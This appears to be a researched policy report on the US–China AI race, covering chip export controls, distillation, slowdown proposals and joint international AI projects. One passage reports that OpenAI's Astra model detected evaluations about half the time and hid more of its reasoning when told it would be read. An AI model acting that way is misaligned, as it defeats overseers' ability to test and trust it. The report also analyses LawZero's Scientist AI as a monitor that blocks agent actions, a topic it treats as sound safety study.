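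American policy has also changed direction several times. In 2025 the White House again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its review of exports of some more powerful chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It tightened other controls in November. A lead that depends on export controls can shrink whenever a president decides that sales or diplomacy matter more.

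### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies got around the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses much of that advice for AI chips.

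The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by dividing its work among them. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission if it starts renting them to such a company.

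The rule requires a licence even when a data centre's remote users train models on behalf of companies in the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and VOA reported that officials will decide each case separately, so nobody could yet observe the rule's full effect in early December.

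Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. One told The Business Times that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. The company's usual schedule would have put it in January. Moonshot also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The same person said that computing capacity within China could not make up for losing all overseas access.

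It is hard to credit the rule with every delay. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a model a quarter of that size, which it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot has also adapted by using Google's and Meta's models, because it finds Anthropic's and OpenAI's harder to distil, one source said.

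Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the restrictions on distillation could widen the gap from between three and six months to nine months. That would be a real gain for the United States, but the rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. In its announcement, the department described the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule is also provisional, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

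### Could a lead last long enough?

Chinese companies stay close behind American ones partly by learning from them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A follower can distill the leader's models, use techniques the leader has already shown to work, or buy the same training data for much less a few months later.

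The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens China's lag behind the United States by about 6.5 months. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put China about 13 months behind. Distillation would cut the gap to about 6.5 months, which fits the average of seven months that Epoch AI measured. The institute had little evidence, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's, so its estimate of distillation's effect could be well off.

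These estimates look different beside the amount of time that people think safety will require.

| Lead or delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Average American lead, by date of public release | 7 months |
| The same lead, counting models that American companies have built but not released | About 9 months |
| Lead if China could not learn from American models | 13 to 14 months |
| Lead that Anthropic thinks policy could secure by 2028 | 12 to 24 months |
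| Delay that Anthropic's chief executive thinks would greatly reduce the risk | 12 to 24 months |
| Delay that the AI Futures Project thinks is necessary | Many years |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two would now be very useful. In 2023 models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers during a pause. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can study.

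Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about how much time is needed, arguing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would use the lead only if China refused and seemed set on racing, by having the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the group's proposal for a joint pause to a fairy tale, because the proposal needs world leaders to set politics and self-interest aside.

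A lead might allow a longer delay than its length suggests. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait another six months for new models to learn from. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and slows to half its usual speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 18 months, and the United States has delayed its progress by nine months. But if China slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, it takes 36 months to catch up, and the delay is 18 months.

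Giving up compute might also shorten the lead less than one would expect, because each further advance takes several times as much compute as the last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, American developers could give up half their compute and still keep about 10 months of a 13-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably stay ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argues that the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China would struggle to advance the frontier by itself.

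Blocking distillation widens the lead, but it also makes Chinese progress depend less on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would do less to slow China. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, Chinese developers can still learn from the code it writes and the steps it takes, and coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

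### Who would slow down?

A lead over China doesn't give any single American company much room to slow down, because its closest competitors are also American. If Anthropic stopped for six months, China might still be behind, but OpenAI probably wouldn't be. Similarly, in Gan's model of three companies, one company's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. To use a national lead for safety, the United States would need rules that cover all its frontier developers.

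*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law to do this. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees. The government could block a model's training or release if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

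The proposal that would most directly affect speed is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent each model from building the next without human understanding.

Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He would keep export controls in place during a slowdown. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. Amodei also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since a leading company has more influence over how others behave but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

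The Institute for Progress is less sure that a slowdown would be worthwhile. It would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies crossed those thresholds, the government would encourage them to move staff and compute into safety research or into spreading the benefits of existing models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they chose measures that would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small.

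They also wanted to avoid systematically disadvantaging more careful companies and countries. A voluntary limit disadvantages more careful companies because it holds back only those that accept it. A legal limit on American developers alone would bind careful and careless American companies alike, but it could still disadvantage the more careful country if American developers really are more careful than Chinese ones. That helps explain why the institute combines preparations for a slowdown with measures to extend the lead.

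American companies have sometimes given up part of a lead. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead by doing this. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. It used the time to improve security and run more tests.

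OpenAI's pause had a less encouraging outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The testers said they could not tell whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, the company's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections.

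The American government has shown less interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins". This fits Qian's finding that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. So far companies have used weeks or a few months of their leads for safety, and the government has not made them use more.

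### Why a six-week delay may buy only a few days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve security and alignment first, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

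The AI Futures Project put the decision into its model of AI progress and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks.

The figures differ so much because six weeks is only the delay to the start of one training run. The arrival of dangerous capabilities depends on all the research that goes into later models, and most of that research continues. Anthropic's staff can still run smaller experiments, find more efficient methods and improve existing models with post-training. When the large run begins, it can use what they learned. Amodei acknowledged that this research would make up some of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but not by enough to account for the difference.

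Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The AI Futures Project expects this to have a larger effect than a six-week delay if the company keeps it up. The wait applies to every new model, and it slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
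|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures come from one group's model and are highly uncertain, so their ranking is more informative than their exact size. A government that wanted to use a lead to gain time would do better to limit the use of compute and AI in research than to postpone individual training runs. Lifland's group favours capping the compute that companies may use for AI research.

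Critics doubt that Anthropic's measures are enough, or even real. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that only six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, separate us from a critical level of AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can see when pretraining begins. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October share prospectus, and it kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Even so, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

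A delay can reduce risk without making dangerous capabilities arrive much later. A hundred more people working on security for six weeks might prevent a theft or find a serious flaw. The two-to-three-day estimate covers only the time gained, and no one has published a measure of how much Anthropic's work during the delay reduced risk.

### Would China race harder?

Critics of seeking a lead point to the security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to protect itself frightens another into doing the same. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* gives a Cold War example. President Nixon publicly gave up biological weapons, but Soviet leaders assumed this was a trick and carried on with the largest biological weapons programme in history. If a rival can misread actual restraint, it can easily misread a slowdown that comes with new export controls.

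China's first response to Amodei's plan suggests that this is happening. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to keep Washington's monopoly on the most advanced AI. American advances can alarm Chinese observers even without new controls. After Anthropic announced Mythos, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounted a machine gun. These statements don't show that China has started a crash programme.

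China is trying to replace American chips. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's processors, and Z.ai is working with Huawei too. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the American lead would probably widen in the near term, but that the switch could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in its own chips years before the controls began, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. This is good evidence that China would have sought its own chips anyway and remains far behind. It is weaker evidence that the controls made no difference, because Chinese developers who can't count on American chips have more reason to buy Huawei's and help improve them.

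Anthropic also argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety when the United States is well ahead. Lifland expects an early American pause to do more to win China's cooperation, because it would show that the United States was serious. There is little evidence for either claim. The Chinese government rejected a plan that combined a slowdown with export controls, but nobody has offered it a slowdown without them.

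The controls may make China more determined to race but less able to. Which effect matters more depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in the next two or three years, China will probably still lack the chips for a successful crash programme, though it could start a hurried one. If it arrives much later, China may have its own supply of good chips and a stronger reason to distrust any American proposal to slow down.

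## Would a project shared by several countries be safer than a national one?

When one country leads, everyone else depends on its restraint. Several governments could instead develop advanced AI together, so that none of them decides alone how fast to go. A shared project would be safer than a national one only if it replaced the national project. If the United States and China carried on as before, the partners would have added another developer to the race, or paid for research that the leading developers could ignore.

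The proposals differ mainly in what the partners would build and whether the United States would take part.

| Design | Who would pay | Who would control it | What it would have to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research programme for a safer kind of AI | A few governments and private donors | An independent board | Any methods or models that careless developers could use |
| A middle-power effort to reach the frontier | The member governments | The members, under an agreement that is hard to leave | Its models, from both China and the United States |
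| A project that includes the United States or all major powers | Governments and AI companies | The United States with its allies, or all the powers together | Its models, from any country outside and from members who might break away |

Only the research programme has public money behind it so far.

### Canada and Germany's money for LawZero

On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to develop what LawZero (2026) called a fundamentally new form of AI. Canada's share is up to C$150 million and Germany's is up to €100 million, according to Mondaq (2026), which publishes law firms' briefings. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts the German share at more than C$160 million, so the C$300 million total is rounded.

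Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI, launched the nonprofit AI lab LawZero in June 2025. It started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough to run for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By February 2026 the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer", according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. That month, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The full C$300 million would be about seven times LawZero's starting funds.

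LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing centre in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. It has not announced how many chips the centre will have. Its announcement mentions no conditions on the funding, such as milestones, safety tests or limits on what it may publish. The contracts may contain some, but unless they are made public, the public can't hold anyone to them.

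LawZero has an independent board, chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. Its board and advisory council include two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to avoid market and government pressure to compromise on safety, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Taking so much public money makes that independence harder to keep. The Canadian and German ministers praised the project both for its safety and for strengthening their countries' technological sovereignty, and a later government might care only about sovereignty.

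### How Scientist AI would work

Most frontier developers now train their models to be agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. LawZero wants to build a system, called Scientist AI, that works out what is probably true and has no goals of its own. The plan has three steps.

1. LawZero trains the system to explain its data instead of imitating the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page says that a drug cures headaches. An ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of why someone wrote that sentence, which might be that the drug works or that the writer sells it.
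2. The system gives each explanation a probability and uses these probabilities to answer questions, including questions about what would happen if someone took a certain action.
3. A developer puts the system between an agent and the outside world. Whenever the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance that it would cause harm. If the chance is above a set threshold, the action is blocked.

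The threshold is hard to set because small risks add up. Suppose a company blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, and its agent takes 1,000 actions that each have a 0.1 per cent chance. Every action passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A threshold low enough to prevent this would also block much useful work. The system would therefore need to judge whole plans as well as single steps, even when each step looks harmless.

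LawZero's September announcement reports no test results. It says Scientist AI should eventually provide guardrails for today's frontier models, speed up science and improve understanding of AI's risks. Before relying on Scientist AI, a developer would want to know whether its estimates stay accurate when a more capable agent is trying to mislead it. The developer would also want evidence that a very capable predictor doesn't acquire goals during training, but no existing test can reliably provide that evidence.

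Even if Scientist AI had no goals of its own, a user could build an agent with it by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to achieve the user's aim and having a simple program carry out each answer. If Scientist AI became as capable as LawZero hopes, LawZero would need to protect it from theft almost as carefully as a frontier company protects its models.

For now this programme is far too small to add a contender to the race, and it doesn't replace one either. American and Chinese companies can keep building agents, and neither Canada nor Germany can make them use LawZero's guardrails. The two governments could require such guardrails on the agents they buy, but if only one of them did, some companies might just sell elsewhere. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that middle powers that want an alternative to American and Chinese AI need common purchasing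 standards to combine their buying power.

The programme's main attraction is that nobody has to decide which country is more careful. Scientist AI could make agents safer wherever developers use it, and if it doesn't work, two governments will have lost a modest sum. The worst outcome would be guardrails that only seem to work, since developers might then give their agents more freedom.

### What middle powers are already building together

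Canada and Germany are also cooperating on ordinary commercial AI. In December 2025 they agreed to launch a Digital Alliance to develop "commercial champions" that could compete globally, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). Their ministers signed the joint declaration on AI in February 2026, alongside the Munich Security Conference, as heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic* reported. They also launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology.

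The most concrete result is a signed agreement between two private AI companies, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, to merge. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the combined company a "Canadian-German champion at the AI frontier". As of September, Canadian officials were discussing whether to help fund it. Gomez thinks some companies exaggerate the risk of human extinction to win rules that would hurt their competitors. But he also wants developers to have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, which is stricter than anything American federal law requires. Even with public money, the merged company would answer to its owners, and the two governments would control it only as far as their funding agreements allowed.

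*Capability club*, a proposal from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), would extend this kind of cooperation to the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share computing power and do joint research on less conventional approaches to AI, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in "AI Gigafactories", supercomputer centres that could host up to 100,000 advanced chips. Other members could use these centres in return for money and access to their own computers. The club would then offer its AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products.

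ECFR recommends that the club start with development and leave rules until later, because most middle powers currently care more about innovation than regulation. Starting with development would make recruiting members easier, but it is the wrong order for safety, because governments have the most influence over a project before they've paid for it. Once the club had computers, staff and customers, any member that proposed a strict limit would be asking the others to give up something they already had.

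Germany is funding both approaches. Besides the €100 million for LawZero's attempt to make AI safer, Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a €125 million contest to create AI laboratories that can compete with American and Chinese ones. In July, SPRIND (2026) announced ten finalists from five European countries.

### The Moonshot

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what a serious attempt to reach the frontier would involve. Anton Leicht, the critic of middle powers' AI regulation, wrote it in response to the American order that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June. The argument's premises are that the best AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that America's allies can't rely on access to it. A country that accepts both has to own a frontier model, whatever it costs. Leicht doubts both premises but thinks recent events have made them more plausible,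 and expects some people to read the plan as proof that the whole idea is hopeless.

No middle power could do it alone. Private investors in these countries don't have enough capital, so governments would have to pay, and no single government could afford it. The members would also have to withstand American pressure, which might extend to trade and military cooperation. Leicht wants a coalition of democracies in which each contributes something the others lack:

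- Europe would provide most of the money and industry, though it has no frontier developer and too little compute.
- Canada and Britain would provide researchers.
- Japan and South Korea would bring money and their position in the chip industry.
- Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres.

Leicht doesn't think Britain, Japan or South Korea can be relied on to join, because they depend too much on the United States for security. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders. The coalition would then start without the chip industries of Japan and South Korea or much of Britain's talent.

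Defection is the greatest danger to such a coalition. The United States could offer one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Each departure would raise the cost for the remaining members and make the next offer more tempting. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and computing access in advance, so that leaving would gain them little. But these irrevocable commitments would also make it harder to stop the project, or for a government to withdraw, if the work came to seem too dangerous. A safer agreement would bind members to stay in the project but allow them to pause it.

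Leicht puts the price at about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's introduction to an interview with Leicht. The public money now available is tiny by comparison.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Canada and Germany's support for LawZero | Up to C$300 million in total |
| Germany's contest for new AI laboratories | €125 million in total |
| The EU's AI Gigafactories | €20 billion in total |
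| Leicht's coalition | About $125 billion a year |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | More than $700 billion in 2026 |

The last figure comes from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match that spending. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks no single middle power could. The five companies spend the equivalent of LawZero's entire grant about every three hours. But much of their spending pays for serving customers, so a coalition would not have to match all of it to train one good model.

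Training may also take less compute than governments assume. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 could do 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A single large European facility could therefore manage a training run of that size.

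But the final training run is only part of the work. Although Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, he thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Frontier companies find those algorithms through many experiments and keep the best ones secret, so a coalition with enough chips for the final run would still need to hire people who already knew the methods or repeat years of experiments. Cheaper training makes the project more feasible, but also makes it easier for other countries to do the same.

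### Would a middle-power model make the race more dangerous?

The Moonshot might combine several national programmes, but it would still add a contender, because none of those programmes is close enough to the frontier to affect the leaders today. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a distant third country adds no risk, but the coalition's purpose would be to get closer to the leaders.

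The danger a rival country added would depend partly on how it felt about losing to the United States. In that model, the leader's safety level can't exceed *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead over its rival and *e* is the rival's enmity. If rivals differ in hostility, we can apply this limit to each of them separately.

Suppose China is seven months behind the United States and a successful coalition is four months behind. The coalition puts more pressure on the United States than China does only if its lag divided by its enmity is smaller than China's, which means its enmity must be more than four-sevenths of China's, or about 57 per cent. A friendly coalition could therefore get closer than China without making the United States any less careful.

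The coalition would form only if its members had lost trust in the United States, and American leaders might see it as a threat whatever its intentions. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a follower four months behind that released its models openly would put the United States "on a clock", because any dangerous capability would soon reach everyone. The open models would also undercut American companies' sales. The American government might respond by speeding up or by cutting the coalition off from chips.

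In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes that middle powers try bargaining, which is less provocative, before the Moonshot. These countries control important parts of the AI supply chain, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. They could form a coalition to trade these for reliable access to American models, and build their own frontier model only if that failed. guywj admits that countries have had limited success with this kind of leverage. But the coalition would not be competing to build frontier AI while it bargained, and the United States could avoid a new competitor by offering good terms.

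### A project led by the United States and its allies

A joint project is more likely to replace national ones if it includes a country that would otherwise run its own. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies form a partnership to carry out frontier training runs. Belfield thinks the partnership could be safer, more secure, more legitimate, less adversarial, more peaceful and less open to misuse than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single state.

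The partnership would be the last of four institutions, all of which depend on controlling advanced chips. Governments would first require developers to assess the risks of large training runs and let outsiders test the models. An International AI Agency would then check that each country enforced these rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The partnership would concentrate frontier training in a few heavily guarded facilities, and allies would join to get access to chips.

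Belfield would build the shared project in five phases. The members would agree on a pilot, run it, and gradually increase their investment if it went well. They would then merge the remaining frontier projects into the shared one and finally negotiate agreements with adversaries.

The order of these phases determines when the partnership would make anyone safer. Until the fourth phase, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would continue their own work, so the partnership would be one more frontier developer. After that phase, it would replace the competition between American companies, which matters because they are one another's closest competitors. A purely national project could also end that competition, but including allies would add some outside control over the American government and give the project a better claim to act for more than one country.

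China would remain outside until the fifth phase. Until then, it would face a single, better-funded developer backed by most of the world's rich democracies, and the same alliance would be restricting its access to chips. Chinese leaders already describe milder American proposals as Cold War tactics, and they would be unlikely to see this one as non-adversarial just because several countries had signed it. If the alliance frightened China into a crash programme before the final phase, an agreement might no longer be possible.

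Concentrating the work in a few places could improve security. Belfield noted that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, where a company could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Reaching the highest levels would probably require help from intelligence agencies, which governments could provide more easily to one project than to several. But a single site would be a more valuable target, and one successful theft would expose everything.

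The plan depends on Belfield's assumption that frontier AI will keep needing far more compute. Belfield expected that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, using tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. A cluster of 100,000 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month would need more than 150 years for that training run. Hardly anyone could train such a model in secret or without the partnership's permission. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the compute needed, and Kaplan's account suggests that this is happening, at least in part. If a small team could train a frontier model with a modest cluster, a chip agreement would exclude fewer careless developers and the partnership would have less to offer its members.

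The plan would also be slow. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. A gradual approach would let members learn from a pilot before committing large sums, but it would help little if dangerous systems arrived within two or three years.

### A CERN for AI or a single global project

Some supporters of joint development want a "CERN for AI", modeled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states share its costs and govern it through a council. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. ECFR suggests that joint research by middle powers could become the basis of such a laboratory.

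CERN's openness suits physics because a discovery about particles rarely gives anyone a dangerous capability. A laboratory that published how to build frontier AI would give its methods to every national project and remove much of its members' reason to pay. If it kept its methods secret, it would lose the openness that lets outsiders check CERN's work. CERN's model suits safety research much better, and LawZero is closer to that model than the Moonshot is. A larger laboratory of this kind could study how to test and control AI without training the most capable systems itself.

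Under the most ambitious proposals, the major powers would jointly own the world's only frontier AI project and ban similar work everywhere else. Only this design would fully replace the American and Chinese projects, because both countries would have to close theirs or hand them over. If it worked, the project would have no rival to beat and could take as long as safety required.

The project's safety would depend on enforcing the ban. Inspectors would need to find any secret attempt to match the project's capabilities, though not every small AI system. They would face the same difficulty as inspectors checking an international pause. A joint project might even make cheating easier, because each member's scientists would learn the best methods. A government that left could then restart its national programme at the frontier instead of several years behind.

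A global monopoly would also concentrate power. If whoever decided how the system could be used abused that control, no competing project would remain to limit the harm. Giving several countries a share of the decision would help, but the people running the project might come to control the system in practice. Before anyone built the system, the member countries would have to agree on who could use it.

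Governments could set up a shared inspectorate without developing AI together. Two days before the LawZero announcement, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global body to oversee AI that would be independent of AI companies, as TVN24 reported. Such a body would leave national developers in place and would not give every member the knowledge needed to build a frontier system.

### Would sharing control slow a project down?

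Supporters of joint projects expect several governments to be more careful than one, because some members would gain less from winning and worry more about an accident. Problems would also be harder to hide if the project's leaders had to explain their decisions to foreign partners. Whether any of this slowed the work would depend on how many members had to agree to stop it.

Suppose five governments vote on whether to go ahead with a training run, each judging the danger independently. If the run is dangerous, each has a 30 per cent chance of recognising this and voting to stop. If it is safe, each has a 10 per cent chance of voting to stop it by mistake. These numbers are invented.

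| Who can stop the run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| A single government running its own project | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 83% | 41% |
| Any three of the five | 16% | 1% |
| Only all five together | 0.2% | Almost zero |

A shared project that any member can stop is much safer than a national one, but it also halts 41 per cent of its safe runs. Under majority rule, a shared project is less likely to stop a dangerous run than a single government would be, because each government usually misses the danger and combining their votes makes that mistake more likely. In reality, governments would share information and often make the same mistakes, so the differences between the rules would be smaller.

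A veto could make a joint project so slow that its members gave up on it. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a joint project that is years behind schedule. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build it and hoped to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 its managers said research would start in 2034. Rivals have stayed in the project despite the delays and serious political conflicts, but none of them expects to lose a war if another country builds a fusion reactor first. Members of an AI project might fear that, so a similar delay would give them a strong reason to restart their own projects.

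A partner country can act as a check on a shared project only if it is willing to disagree. The closest precedent for a shared race is the atomic bomb. In August 1943 Britain and the United States agreed at Quebec to combine their work, and each promised not to use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the project's most important decision, but in July 1945 it consented without seriously trying to slow things down, because it shared the American government's aims.

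The project also leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Americans at Los Alamos spied for the Soviets too, so cooperation wasn't the only weakness. But every additional country brings staff the others haven't vetted themselves, and with AI a single copied file could contain the finished system.

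Sharing the work didn't prevent a separate British project either. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain. Britain used what its scientists had learned in America to help build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. This shows how a joint project can create a new competitor after it ends, and why partners would need to settle in advance who keeps the staff, the methods and the models, though one wartime case can't show what would happen with AI.

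A joint AI project could also drift into racing without breaking up. Ministers would have to justify its cost to voters, and catching up with the United States or China is easier to explain than waiting for better safety tests. The members might begin with a programme like LawZero's, then add compute to make its guardrails work on larger models, and later sell the resulting AI to recover their investment, and each step could seem reasonable. To prevent this, the founding agreement could limit the capabilities of the models the project trains and require every member's approval to raise the limit. This veto would protect safety without holding up research below the limit.

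## Can partner countries get chips and AI models without joining the race?

Most governments want to use frontier AI more than they want to build it. They can pay for access to a model, host a foreign company's data centre, buy chips, or download a model whose developer publishes the weights. The more freely a country can use such help, the more easily it could use it to start a frontier programme. But a country that could suddenly lose its access has a reason to want its own model.

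### What each kind of access allows

| Kind of access | Could the recipient train a frontier model with it? | Could the supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model over the internet | No, though it could distil the answers into its own models | Yes, within hours |
| Hosting a foreign company's data centre | Only by renting the chips or seizing the site | Yes, but the chips would stay in the country |
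| Owning chips | Yes, with enough chips and skilled staff | Only future chips, repairs and software updates |
| Holding downloadable weights | Not from scratch, though it could train the existing model further | No |

Owning chips brings a country closest to the frontier. The United States first approved 35,000 chips for each of two Gulf companies. If each of Nvidia's GB300 chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, a cluster of that many GB300s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. According to Jared Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs, most of the company's 2026 models were trained with fewer operations than that. The cluster's owner would still lack the frontier companies' methods, but it would no longer be short of compute.

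A host has much less control. It supplies land and electricity, while the foreign company runs the machines and decides who may use them. If the host's government seized the building, it would have to keep the chips working without their maker's help, and encryption might stop it from reading any models stored there.

Running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold it. Serving a whole country would take many such servers, but one ministry could manage with a few.

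### Chips for the Gulf

Until 2025 the United States blocked large exports of AI chips to the Gulf states because it feared they would end up in China. It then began approving sales, on terms that vary by country.

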